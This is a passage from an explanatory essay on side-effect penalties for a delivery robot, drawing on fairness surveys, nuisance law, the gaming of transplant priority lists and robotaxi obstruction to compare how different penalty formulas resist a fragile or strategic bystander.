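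A total of 591 economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany answered in 1989, 1990, 1993 and 1994, in two cohorts each year. Another 67 students from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania answered in 1997 and 1998. The table pools the German cohorts and covers four of the six situations. In each one, the worst-off group comes first.

| Choice | Germany: helped the worst-off in the first version | Germany: in all four versions | Baltic states: in all four versions |
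|---|---|---|---|
| Disability training or schooling for gifted children | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| Dialysis machines or vitamins, first for pregnant women, then for more groups | 74% | 44% | 22% |
| Dialysis machines or Bordeaux wine | 99% | 97% | 73% |
| Cheap clothing for the poor or Bordeaux wine | 98% | 87% | 52% |

What the other people would receive mattered at least as much as how many of them there were. Hardly any German students took dialysis away from patients to please wine drinkers, however many groups of wine drinkers there were. When the alternative was vitamins for pregnant women, a quarter of the students immediately chose the vitamins over dialysis. A worst-off penalty can't make this distinction because it depends only on the worst-off person.

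The number of gifted children also mattered. About a third of the German students who began by helping the person with the disability had switched to the gifted children by the time there were four of them, and many who switched said it was because more people would benefit. The questionnaire stopped at four, so we don't know what they would have said about 99. Being asked nearly the same question four times in a row may also have led some students to think they were supposed to change their minds.

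One of the remaining situations set famine relief in Africa against a German environmental program. Gaertner and Jungeilges point out that the students could easily see themselves benefiting from the program. Only 38% of the German students chose famine relief in all four versions. In a dormitory vote on the robot's route, nearly everyone would have a similar personal stake.

The Baltic results are surprising, especially the 3%. Gaertner and Jungeilges suggest that the need to catch up economically outweighed other considerations, and that the Soviet period had left little concern for people with disabilities. But these students answered in English, and more of them gave sequences of answers that are hard to interpret, so misunderstanding may explain part of the difference.

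Opinions can also shift within one university. Gaertner and Jungeilges thought their German students' judgments were stable from 1989 to 1994. Gaertner (2011) notes that most studies of this kind are snapshots, but his *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* reports answers to two such questions from Osnabrück over roughly 15 years. *Untersuchungen zur Einschätzung von Gerechtigkeit* (2005), also covering fifteen years at a German university, concluded that concern for the worst-off had become considerably weaker. If a designer set the weight of a penalty by survey, the robot's behavior would depend on where and when the survey took place.

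### Choosing a rule before knowing your own position

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested this question with students in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) combined the early results with later experiments at three North American universities and in Warsaw.

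In the basic design, groups of five students learned about four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible (maximin).
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the top and the bottom.

The students took a test to make sure they understood the principles, then discussed them, usually for about 25 minutes. If they agreed unanimously on one, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted it, randomly gave each student a place in it, and paid them accordingly. In some later versions, the students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in a difficult sociology text, but they did not know what the task would be when they chose a principle.

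Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, 10 chose the plain average, 7 chose to limit the gap, and only one chose maximin.

These results count against maximin more than the answers to the fruit questions did. The students were choosing a rule for a whole society's incomes, which is close to what Rawls had in mind, though they had only small sums of money at stake. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the worst outcome more frightening by lowering the lowest incomes. In another version, they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute deductions from it. Neither change made maximin popular. The version with deductions is the closest to a side-effect penalty, which also concerns losses.

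The groups did care about the worst-off. At each North American university, the average guaranteed minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above the $10,000 that the experimenters treated as a poverty line. The Polish average was about $19,700. In the recorded discussions, many students worried that people would starve without a minimum, and many worried that too high a minimum would remove the incentive to work. The worry about incentives has no obvious counterpart in the corridor, where the robot avoiding Dana's door doesn't make anyone work less, so part of these students' case against maximin doesn't apply there.

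*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group would follow a principle of giving priority to the worst-off members or of aiming for the largest total. In one version, the members gathered wood from fields with different numbers of trees. Participants who did not know their own position chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who did, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it would affect them.

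This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, but the participants had no option of a guaranteed minimum. Someone who wanted to protect the people at the bottom without sacrificing everything else for them had to pick one of the two extremes. The assistant was also distributing help, and anyone could see who had few trees. It did not have to estimate how much a disturbance hurt someone, and a fragile or dishonest bystander gets her influence through that estimate.

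### Disadvantages that people could have avoided

None of these experiments varied whether the worst-off person was responsible for her position. Schokkaert and Devooght (1999), in *Responsibility-sensitive fair compensation in different cultures*, used questionnaires in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia to study which disadvantages people think deserve compensation. Whether a person had control over the disadvantage seemed important to respondents. Arneson and Cohen proposed roughly the same test in 1989, so people other than philosophers find it natural too.

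But respondents clearly rejected full compensation, even for things outside a person's control, and preferred rules that redistribute less. A designer could imitate this by counting only part of a bystander's extra sensitivity. This would reduce Dana's influence but might not end it, because the robot would still take route B for her if it counted at least about 43% of the difference between her losses and an ordinary student's.

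Gaertner and Schwettmann (2007), in *Equity, Responsibility and the Cultural Dimension*, also found that responsibility matters to respondents when they can attribute it to particular people. This finding fits the Friday cake, which has one owner who put it there on purpose. It helps less with Dana's room, where Ivy is responsible for the arrangement but Dana would be hurt.

The three countries also differed. Belgian students favored redistribution the most, and Indonesian students were the most conservative. When Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, asked who should get a good that can't be divided, Belgians leaned toward equal resources, Burkinese students gave a lot of weight to innate capacities, and Indonesians looked at what people had actually produced. A quiet corridor is similarly indivisible, because the robot either uses it or doesn't,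 so the three groups might well have disagreed about Dana too.

### Why a majority cannot settle the matter

Some of the majority views in these studies would be strange rules to give a robot. Belgian and Burkinabe respondents in Schokkaert and Devooght's study decisively rejected the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Many also thought that talented people who don't use their talents productively should be punished. A designer could reasonably leave out both views, but would then need a reason other than popularity to include the others.

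Yaari and Bar-Hillel treated their percentages as evidence rather than proof. They followed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments to each other until further changes would do more harm than good. A conflict with nearly everyone's judgment counts strongly against a principle, but a good principle can sometimes show that a judgment was wrong. That 82% of respondents helped Smith is evidence that his metabolism gives him a claim, but it can't prove this, just as the Baltic students' answers couldn't prove that the person with the disability had no claim.

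The surveys provide even less evidence about strategic behavior. Yaari and Bar-Hillel limited their study to people who regard telling the truth as a moral obligation, because rules that draw honest reports from selfish people are rare and have other faults. In their vitamin questions, doctors had established what each man's body could absorb. In the fruit questions, nobody could gain by exaggerating or had damaged his own metabolism to get more grapefruit.

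A designer who followed the most popular answers would give people a reason to do both. When Smith got 20 units of benefit from each fruit and Jones got 100 from each grapefruit, the most popular division gave Smith eight grapefruit if his metabolism was the cause and none if his taste was. A man who disliked fruit would therefore gain eight grapefruit by persuading a doctor that he had a medical problem.

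## Records from courts, transplant lists and vehicles that yield to people

Nobody in the surveys could gain by seeming fragile. People who sue a noisy neighbor or step in front of a driverless car can, and doctors can gain by making a patient seem fragile when they list the patient for a new liver. None of these people faced a worst-off penalty, but they had real stakes in the outcome.

### A church bell and the ordinary listener

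Private nuisance law lets people sue when activity on nearby land interferes with the use of their own. Judges applying it faced a problem like Dana's in the nineteenth century. Jesse Rogers was recovering from severe sunstroke in a house near a Catholic church in Massachusetts. According to Megan Petersen's case summary for law students, *Rogers v. Elliott*, he had convulsions when the church bell rang. His doctor told the custodian, Thomas Elliott, that the bell was the cause. Elliott said he would keep ringing it whatever happened to Rogers, and he rang it again the next day.

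Rogers lost his case, *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888). Justice Knowlton, writing for the court, held that noise should be judged by its effect on "people generally", not on people who are painfully sensitive or have learned to put up with anything. Otherwise a factory could become unlawful when a new tenant moved in next door, a guest came to stay, or a sick neighbor had a bad night. Knowlton thought such an uncertain standard would "paralyze industrial enterprises".

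A robot with a worst-off penalty has the instability Knowlton feared. It uses the bedroom corridor (route A) until Dana moves in, switches to the common room (route B), and returns to the corridor when she leaves. Under Knowlton's standard it would always use the corridor, and Dana would lose 8 points at every delivery. The court decided only that Rogers had no legal right to silence. It left open how Elliott should have answered the request as a matter of humanity.

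An English court reached a similar result for a business a year later, in *Robinson v. Kilvert* (1889). A tenant stored paper above a cellar that his landlords heated, and the warmth dried out one delicate kind of brown paper. He lost because the heat did not harm ordinary paper or make his workers uncomfortable. Lady Justice Whipple (2026), in *Barnes Davison Thomas & Anor v Martin Craig Nicholas & Ors*, discusses the case alongside one from 1902, in which electric trams in Cape Town disturbed the signals in a telegraph company's undersea cable. The telegraph company also lost, and the judges said that nobody can "increase the liabilities of his neighbour" by putting his own property to a special use.

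Under that principle, Ivy would get no protection for her dominoes, the vulnerability she created to make the robot move. Neither would innocent people like the paper merchant, who was not trying to control how his landlords used their cellar.

The mink case is closer to the robot's situation, because the company learned about the harm while it was still happening. Judge Hamley (1954), in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*, describes a logging company in Washington State that began blasting a road in May 1951, two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mink mothers are very excitable for a few weeks after giving birth. The ranch manager estimated that the frightened mothers had killed 35 or 40 of their kittens before he told the company. The company then cut a normal charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14, but it kept blasting. Its officials said that pausing for several weeks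 would have meant running the logging operation for another season.

The trial court awarded Foster $1,953.68 for losses after the warning, and the state's supreme court reversed the award. Nobody else nearby had suffered unreasonably, and Hamley attributed the loss to the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink" rather than to the normal dangers of blasting. The court decided only that Foster could not recover under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they took every care. It mentioned other possible grounds for recovery, including a state law that required notice, at certain times of year, before blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm. Such a law protects a fragile group, but it specifies both the group and the distance in advance.

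In 1940, a Scottish court had ruled the other way in a case about silver foxes that lost their cubs after a council blasted a bridge. As Whipple recounts, a witness with lifelong experience of breeding animals said the blasting would also have affected some sows on a pig farm. So the fox farmer had evidence about ordinary livestock, which Foster lacked.

### When frailty counts in full

Once somebody wrongs a frail person, the law holds the wrongdoer responsible for all the harm the wrong causes, even if most people would have been hurt less. Lawyers call this the thin-skull or eggshell-skull rule. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate's previously injured shin, and the classmate lost the use of the leg. The court held the boy responsible for all the harm, though the kick would hardly have hurt most children. In the English case *Smith v. Leech Brain*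 (1962), a careless employer let molten metal burn a worker's lip. The burn set off a fatal cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and the employer had to pay for the worker's death.

Courts use the ordinary-sensitivity standard to help decide whether anyone has done wrong, and the frail-victim rule to decide how much a wrongdoer owes. The two rules are therefore consistent, even though Rogers got nothing for convulsions and Vosburg got full damages for a tap on the shin.

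Both can apply in a single nuisance case. In *Emms v. Polya* (1973), a playwright in London complained about building work next door. The judge thought him more sensitive to noise than an ordinary resident, but found the noise bad enough to be a nuisance to anybody, and he recovered £350. Lord Justice Nugee, one of the other judges in the 2026 case, draws the general lesson that a sensitive person can't use his sensitivity to meet the threshold, but can recover for it once the threshold is met.

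Suppose a court set the threshold in the dormitory at a loss of 3 points for an ordinary student. An ordinary student loses 1 point with Route A, so Dana could claim nothing for her 8-point loss. With Route B, an ordinary student loses 4 points, so a student who lost 12 could claim all 12.

There are several reasons to treat the two questions differently. People need to know beforehand what they may do on their own land, and they often can't know who is ill next door. Courts can set the amount of damages later, after doctors have examined the victim. Fairness is another reason. Elliott and Rogers were both using property in ordinary ways, so one blameless person had to give way to another. The boy who kicked his classmate had no right to do so, and if he didn't pay for the extra harm, his victim would have to bear it. English judges add that nuisance law protects the usefulness of land, not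 the comfort of the particular people who live on it.

Under a worst-off penalty, the largest loss determines both whether the robot should avoid an action and how heavily the action counts against it. The frail-victim rule therefore gives less support to such a penalty than it may seem to. The rule supports counting Dana's loss in full after the robot has carelessly run into her, but it doesn't help decide whether the robot may use the corridor.

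### Foreseeing the harm

English judges later considered replacing the sensitivity test with the question of whether the harm was foreseeable. Estates Gazette's *Morris (t/a Soundstar Studio) v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd (formerly Railtrack plc)* reports that the magnetic field from track circuits installed in 1994 interfered with electric guitars in a recording studio 80 meters from the line. The first judge sided with the studio. He found that electric guitars were a normal part of modern life, and the railway had already paid damages to other studios after complaints in 1991. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2004 because the earlier complaints came from studios in arches directly under the tracks, and experts showed that the field was too weak at 80 meters for anyone to have expected trouble.

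One appeal judge suggested that the old question about sensitive uses was no longer the right one to ask. That would help the studio in the next such case, because the railway now knows how its circuits affect guitars at that distance. If liability depended only on what the defendant could foresee, a fragile neighbor would gain influence by telling people about her fragility, just as Dana gains control of the worst-off penalty when the robot learns about her migraines.

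The older test returned in the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), a case about a museum viewing platform from which visitors could see into people's flats. The residents won by three votes to two, and the majority said that special sensitivity still matters. No5's *Sensitivity and foreseeability in private nuisance* (2026), a review by a group of barristers, points out that the Supreme Court did not disapprove of also using foreseeability. The law was therefore unclear when the Court of Appeal heard a case about falcons in February 2026.

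Two brothers in Cornwall bred falcons next to land controlled by a Mr. Thomas. Thomas had known since December 2020 that loud noise and looming objects could harm the birds in the breeding season. In the spring of 2022, a scaffolding business on his land dropped metal poles, his workers dug out granite for a barn, and somebody parked a broken-down digger beside the pens with its bucket raised. Three falcons died, some eggs were damaged, and the trial judge awarded £258,500.

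The Court of Appeal upheld the award in July 2026, although one of its three judges would have overturned it. The judges held by two to one that there was no nuisance, because the breeders had shown that the noise was excessive for falcons but had not shown that it would have disturbed ordinary uses of the land, and a raised bucket would bother few people. A different majority of two held that Thomas had been negligent, because he knew about the danger and could easily have avoided it.

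Nugee, who was in both majorities, set a limit on a landowner's duty to a sensitive neighbor. The duty should not stop the landowner from carrying on an ordinary activity altogether, but he may not choose a harmful way of doing it if another way is "equally available for his purposes". Thomas had to park the digger somewhere else, but the breeders could not have stopped him from owning one. Under a side-effect penalty that followed this rule, a fragile bystander could change how an agent acts but could not stop it from acting.

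The corridor differs from the falcon case in an important way. Moving the digger would have harmed nobody, but if the robot moves from route A to route B, the other nine students lose 27 points. A simple reading of the rule would still send the robot through the common room, because both routes are equally available for its purposes. But the judges compared one landowner's convenience with one neighbor's loss, and they had no reason to decide what should happen if sparing the falcons had disturbed nine other farms.

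Lord Justice Moylan, who dissented on negligence, thought the new duty let the breeders increase their neighbor's liabilities by choosing a sensitive trade, which nuisance law does not allow. He also found the duty hard to apply. Falcons get used to regular noise, even from a shooting range, so he could see why Thomas's lawyer said that even a falcon expert would be unsure what it forbade.

The ordinary-sensitivity standard still lets some newcomers restrict their neighbors. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner whose family had used noisy equipment there for up to 60 years, and the doctor won his suit over the noise. A consulting room was normal in that part of London, and English law gives no defense to someone for having been there first. If a quiet study corner counts as an ordinary use of a student common room, Ivy could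 set one up there and have a stronger claim than she had with her dominoes.

The standard also has an exception for malice. In 1936, a court ordered a man in Kent to stop firing a gun near his neighbor's fox farm. The foxes' nervousness didn't matter because he had fired the gun to hurt the business.

Court records are a poor guide to how often people exploit their own fragility. Only serious disputes reach a judge, and none of these claimants seems to have acquired a sensitivity in order to control a neighbor. The records do show how much work it takes to establish that a sensitivity is real and that someone knew about it. The falcon trial lasted nine days and involved seventeen witnesses of fact, as well as experts and about 3,600 pages of documents, while the robot has only minutes to choose its route.

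### Livers for the sickest first

Transplant lists are closer to maximin because they are meant to put the worst-off patient first. They also show how professionals act when who benefits depends on a measure of need.

Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, studied a change in the US rules for liver transplant priority on March 1, 2002. Patients in intensive care units had previously moved ahead of all other patients, regardless of how sick each patient was. The new rules ranked patients only by clinical measurements of sickness. Around that time, the country performed about 6,000 liver transplants a year, and about 2,500 people a year died waiting.

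The number of patients who were in intensive care at the time of their transplant dropped sharply after the new rule, which should have made little difference if doctors had been using intensive care only for medical reasons. Better health can't explain the drop, because the patients who received livers were, if anything, sicker than before. Both intensive care use and the share of relatively healthy patients in intensive care fell most where several transplant centers competed for the same livers. Snyder concludes that centers had been placing patients in intensive care to move them up the list.

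In the most notorious case, authorities accused the University of Illinois transplant program in Chicago of recording patients as being in intensive care when they were not. According to press reports, some spent weekends at home, one performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was at a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, fined the university $2 million.

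The statistical evidence is less direct than the case of the clown. Areas with several centers tend to be large cities, which may differ from other places in other ways. Snyder allowed for separate trends in each area and for changes over time in each region, but concedes that some versions of the analysis did not give statistically significant results. An earlier study of hearts by Scanlon and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern. Areas with more centers had a larger share of recipients in the top category in the three years before a 1999 rule made that category less subjective, but the link disappeared afterward.

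Snyder found no evidence that these exaggerations took livers away from the sickest patients. Recipients in areas with competing centers did not become noticeably sicker after the rule changed, as they should have if the centers had been diverting livers to healthier people. Each center apparently used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the list, so the exaggerations largely canceled out.

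This result would not hold under a worst-off penalty. If every transplant center exaggerates equally, the order of patients is unchanged and the liver still goes to somebody, but a robot can also do nothing. If all ten students doubled their reported losses, the largest would be 16 on route A and 8 on route B. Route B would still be better than A, but it would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the robot would stay in the kitchen.

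Livers also differ from quiet corridors because each liver can go to only one patient. When a center moves one patient up the list, others move down, so rival centers have a reason to notice and complain. The person who misreports is usually a doctor, who may be acting for the patient, the center or both. This is more like Ivy giving Dana the room on the corridor in the dormitory than Fay lying about her own losses, since the person whose frailty counts did not arrange anything.

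### False dialysis and real pumps

Blood test results are harder to dispute than a decision to put a patient in intensive care, but a hospital can still report false ones. Germany began using the American score for liver patients at the end of 2006. The score combines three blood measurements and runs from 6 to 40. One measurement is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. It adds 9.57 times its natural logarithm to the score. Patients on regular dialysis are assigned a creatinine value of 4, so if a hospital falsely reports dialysis for a patient whose true value is 1, the score rises by 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points.

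In 2012, investigators found that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that never happened, among other falsehoods. Auditors then examined all 24 German liver transplant programs and in 2013 reported systematic violations at four of them. Most programs passed the audit, though all 24 faced much the same incentive. Parliament made such false reports a crime in 2013, too late for the law to apply to the Göttingen surgeon, whom a court acquitted of attempted manslaughter in 2015.

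Many people blamed the scandal for a fall in organ donation, but it can't account for the whole decline. Germany had 1,296 deceased donors in 2010, 1,200 in 2011 and 876 in 2013, and the first drop came before anyone had heard about Göttingen.

Checking records can expose a false claim of dialysis, because the patient was never connected to a machine. It is less useful for heart transplants, where a doctor can raise a patient's priority with a treatment the patient really receives. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority tiers for adult heart patients with six. Under the old rules, patients on closely monitored high-dose drug infusions shared the top tier with patients on a balloon pump, a device in the aorta that helps the heart for days or weeks. The new rules put patients on infusions in the third tier and generally put those on a balloon pump in the second, so a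 doctor could regain some of a patient's lost priority by switching from infusions to a pump.

Huckaby and colleagues (2020), in *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation*, found that the share of transplant recipients with a balloon pump rose from under a tenth to about a quarter after the rules changed. This rise alone doesn't prove that anyone changed a treatment to gain priority, because the new rules sent hearts to patients with pumps sooner. Their share of recipients would have risen even if doctors had treated everyone as before.

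New listings are a better test, because the rules for allocating hearts don't directly determine who joins the list. Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, found that centers also listed more new candidates with balloon pumps and fewer on high-dose infusions. That is hard to explain without some response to the rules, but doctors may have acted in good faith. Both treatments suit many of the same patients, and a doctor who thinks a patient will die without a heart may decide that a pump is now the better choice, partly because the patient will get a heart sooner with one.

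A balloon pump carries real risks, such as bleeding and poor circulation in the leg, and often confines the patient to bed. The records are accurate, so an auditor would find nothing false in them. Intensive care for a patient who doesn't need it falls somewhere between the two cases, since the patient may really occupy the bed without needing it.

A pump differs from Ivy's dominoes because it is a treatment and may help the patient. It is more like the case of the student who stops taking her migraine tablets, where the record shows a real illness but not the reason for it. Both cases show that a penalty based on verified facts can lead people to change those facts. A robot that gave extra weight to students with a doctor's letter would probably be shown more letters, some false and many true.

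### Pedestrians, children and robotaxis

Vehicles that must yield have been tested on strangers, and a stranger doesn't need a medical record to stop one. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyze encounters in which a pedestrian and a car both want to go first. He treats these as a version of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but a collision is worst for both.

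An automated car is easier to obstruct than a human-driven one if pedestrians can rely on it more to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 100,000 points by being hit. If human drivers fail to stop one time in a thousand, she loses 100 points on average by stepping out, so she waits. If automated cars fail to stop one time in a million, she loses 0.1 points on average by stepping out, so she does.

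Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity, which could make city streets more pleasant to walk in but automated cars too slow to be popular. He also considers that cities might put up fences or punish people who step into the road, or that people might keep driving themselves. He bases these conclusions on a model rather than on observations of pedestrians.

The pedestrian puts herself in real danger, but the danger disappears as soon as the car stops. This resembles a created vulnerability. Unlike a bystander who controls a worst-off penalty, she doesn't need to be unusually fragile, since anyone's body is fragile next to a car. The car also gives way to whoever is in front of it, without comparing that person's possible loss with what other people lose by waiting.

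Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed children persistently blocking a robot's path in a Japanese shopping mall. Some insulted the robot, and a few kicked or punched it. The researchers used a statistical model of when the abuse happened and a simulation of how people walk through the mall to help the robot leave before abuse started. Children abused the robot less in a trial at the mall.

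The children were not trying to send the robot anywhere in particular, and most were probably curious about what it would do. The study is therefore evidence that people will obstruct a machine that gives way, but not that they will do so to gain something. Having the robot move away from children reduces obstruction, but if the robot were offering help, well-behaved children would get less of it because others had obstructed the robot.

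Adults have stopped robotaxis for several reasons. In 2023, activists in San Francisco repeatedly immobilized empty driverless cars to protest their expansion. In September 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles, people vandalized and burned several Waymo cars, and the company suspended service in part of the city.

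The woman's case is the most relevant of these. The car put the safety of the men in front of it ahead of her journey, as it should, but the delay put her at risk. A side-effect penalty leaves out the person the agent works for, so it might record no harm while two strangers trapped a passenger. The Los Angeles fires are less relevant, because a crowd can burn a car whether or not it has a rule about yielding.

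These incidents prove that people can stop robotaxis, but a handful of widely reported cases can't show how often they do. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025, and companies see far more minor obstructions than the press does. Waymo's managers said in 2025 that they had made the cars more assertive because a car that always held back could not cope with busy streets. This suggests that excessive yielding had been a practical problem, though much of it may have happened in ordinary traffic, without anyone taking advantage of the cars.

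Self-driving cars also get stuck when nobody is trying to stop them. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. The company said the cars could normally cross such junctions unaided but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had come in at once.

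## Changes to the penalty, compared on one example

Judges, transplant authorities and robotaxi companies have all changed their rules to limit what one fragile or strategic person can cause. A designer can try to do the same by changing the penalty's formula. Most of the candidate rules come from other fields, and nobody seems to have tested them as side-effect penalties against a fragile bystander, so this section compares them mainly through arithmetic.

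In the dormitory example, the delivery is worth 10 points and the robot subtracts twice the largest loss. On route A, nine students lose 1 point each and Dana loses 8. On route B, the nine students lose 4 points each and Dana loses 3. The robot takes route B.

### Capping each person's loss

If each loss is capped at 4.5 points, the penalty never exceeds 9, so a delivery worth 10 always goes ahead. In general, a cap prevents freezing if it is lower than the task's value divided by the penalty weight, which here is 10 / 2 = 5. An errand worth 4 points would need a cap below 2.

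The cap does not stop one bystander from steering the robot. Dana's 8 points on route A count as 4.5, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2, and the robot still takes B. Fay, who is a quarter as sensitive as Dana, can get the same result by claiming the same losses as Dana, and Ivy can with her dominoes. A cap of 4 or less would stop both of them, because the largest counted loss would be the same on both routes. But the robot would then treat Dana losing 3 points the same as Dana losing 8.

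People who are more fragile than Dana do worse. A student with twice her sensitivity loses 16 points on A and 6 on B. Both losses count as 4.5, so the routes tie. If the robot breaks ties by total loss, it takes A and the student loses 16. It would have taken B if she had been only as fragile as Dana.

A cap also makes a death count the same as a spoiled evening. If delivering a peanut dish would kill Chloe, her death would count as 4.5 points, and the robot would still deliver the dish because 10 − 9 is greater than 0.

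### Rescaling everyone to the same range

The designer can divide each person's losses by that person's largest loss instead of capping large losses. Dana's losses become 1 on route A and 0.375 on route B, and an ordinary student's become 0.25 and 1. Multiplying all of Dana's losses by 100 no longer affects the penalty. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) similarly rescale people's values so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and best policy scores 1.

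Each route is now the worst one for somebody, so the largest rescaled loss is 1 on both. A robot that can alternate does better by taking A on 5 evenings in 11, which keeps everyone's average rescaled loss at or below 0.66. (With the original losses, a robot that could alternate would take A on one evening in eight.)

Rescaling gives too much weight to people with little at stake. Suppose Kit moves into Dana's room. Kit can only just hear the trolley and loses 0.1 points on A and nothing on B. Rescaling turns these losses into 1 and 0. The robot then uses the common room on 3 evenings in 7, and each time the other nine lose 27 more points to spare Kit a loss of 0.1 points.

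Lying about proportions also still works. If Dana claims that the common room bothers her 90% as much as the corridor does, she seems badly off whatever the robot does, so the robot compensates by taking A on only 2 evenings in 17. Her true average loss falls from 5.3 points to 3.6.

The choice of scale also matters. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) treat each person's preferences as a list of weights and scale the list to length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the two routes are the features people care about, Dana's weights for A and B become 0.94 and 0.35, and an ordinary student's become 0.24 and 0.97. The largest loss is now slightly smaller on A (0.94) than on B (0.97), so the robot takes A every evening. Dana can make it take B again by claiming not to mind the common room at all.

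### Averaging the largest losses

Averaging the losses of several of the worst-off people also reduces one person's control. If the robot averages the two largest losses, A scores (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and B scores 4, so it chooses B. If it averages the three largest, A scores 3.33 and B still scores 4, so it chooses A.

Statisticians call the average over the worst share of cases the conditional value at risk. In a group of ten students, the worst-off 20% is two people and the worst-off 30% is three. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that this kind of average, applied to gaps in how a classifier treats different groups, never exceeds the largest gap. A designer who switches to this average without raising the penalty's weight therefore makes the penalty smaller, though it covers more people.

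Both versions belong to the generalized Gini family, which Alamdari and colleagues suggested for considerate agents. The designer sorts the losses from largest to smallest and multiplies them by weights that never increase down the list. Weights of 1, 0, 0, … give the worst-off penalty; ½, ½, 0, … give the average of the two largest losses; and equal weights give the ordinary average. A mixture of the largest loss and the average also belongs to the family. With such a mixture, the agent in the corridor chooses A when the average has more than about 65% of the weight.

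Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, explains that this family narrows to maximin if we add the assumption that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is always an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. Taking a total of 27 points from nine students to save Dana 5 is such a transfer, and it loses more than 80% of the points. A designer who finds that too wasteful has a reason to prefer one of the milder weightings.

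Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, restate a guarantee that the average loss over the worst-off share of cases is at least as high as the average loss of any group making up at least that share of the population. When the robot averages over the worst-off 30% of ten students, no group of three or more can lose more on average than the robot counts. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups, so Dana alone can lose 8 while the robot counts 3.33.

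### Power means

A power mean counts everyone's loss but gives large losses extra weight. The designer raises each loss to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss. With p = 3, the raised losses add up to 521 on A and 603 on B, so the robot takes A. With p = 3.5, they add up to about 1,457 and 1,199, so it takes B. The robot's choice changes at a p of about 3.2.

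*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derives these means from standard fairness axioms and calls the result "malfare", a measure of overall harm. The paper notes that minimizing malfare generally differs from turning losses into gains and maximizing welfare. For example, suppose the designer subtracts each student's loss from a starting level and multiplies the results together. If everyone starts at 20, route A wins. If everyone starts at 8.01, route B wins, because Dana would have almost nothing left on A. The choice of route therefore depends on the starting level, which a power mean of losses doesn't need.

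The table keeps the penalty weight at 2 and multiplies both of Dana's losses by k, as before.

| What the robot doubles and subtracts | A | B | Choice at k = 1 | Switches to B above | Freezes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 8 | 4 | B | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Average of the two largest | 4.5 | 4 | B | 0.9 | 2 |
| Average of the three largest | 3.3 | 4 | A | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 4.5 | 3.9 | B | 0.9 | 2.6 |
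| Power mean, p = 2 | 2.7 | 3.9 | A | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Average of all ten | 1.7 | 3.9 | A | never | 5.1 |

None of the intermediate rules makes it much harder to freeze the robot. Averaging the three largest losses raises the necessary k only from 1.7 to 2.3. These rules can also fail to protect an honest person while protecting a dishonest one. Under the average of the three largest, the robot takes the corridor despite Dana's real migraines, but it would go through the common room for Fay if she claimed slightly more than 1.25 times Dana's losses.

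Averaging the largest losses protects better against capture in large buildings, provided the designer chooses a share of people and not a fixed number. With 100 students, averaging the three largest losses gives the same thresholds as with ten. Averaging the worst 30% covers thirty losses, so Dana has no effect on the robot until k passes about 15. A power mean gives protection between these two. With p = 2, the k needed to change the route grows with the square root of the number of other students, from 1.6 with nine to 5.2 with 99.

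### Penalizing the spread

Ge and colleagues consider a different adjustment, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average welfare. For losses, this means adding that multiple to the average loss. The standard deviation is 2.1 on A and 0.3 on B, so the robot takes B if the multiplier is above about 1.2.

This rule can hurt the person it is meant to help. With a multiple of 1.5, A scores 4.85 and B scores 4.35, so the robot chooses B. Suppose the building gives Dana a soundproof booth in the common room, so she loses nothing on B. The average loss on B falls to 3.6, but the standard deviation rises to 1.2 because she is now much better off than everyone else. B now scores 5.4, so the robot switches to the corridor (A), where Dana loses 8.

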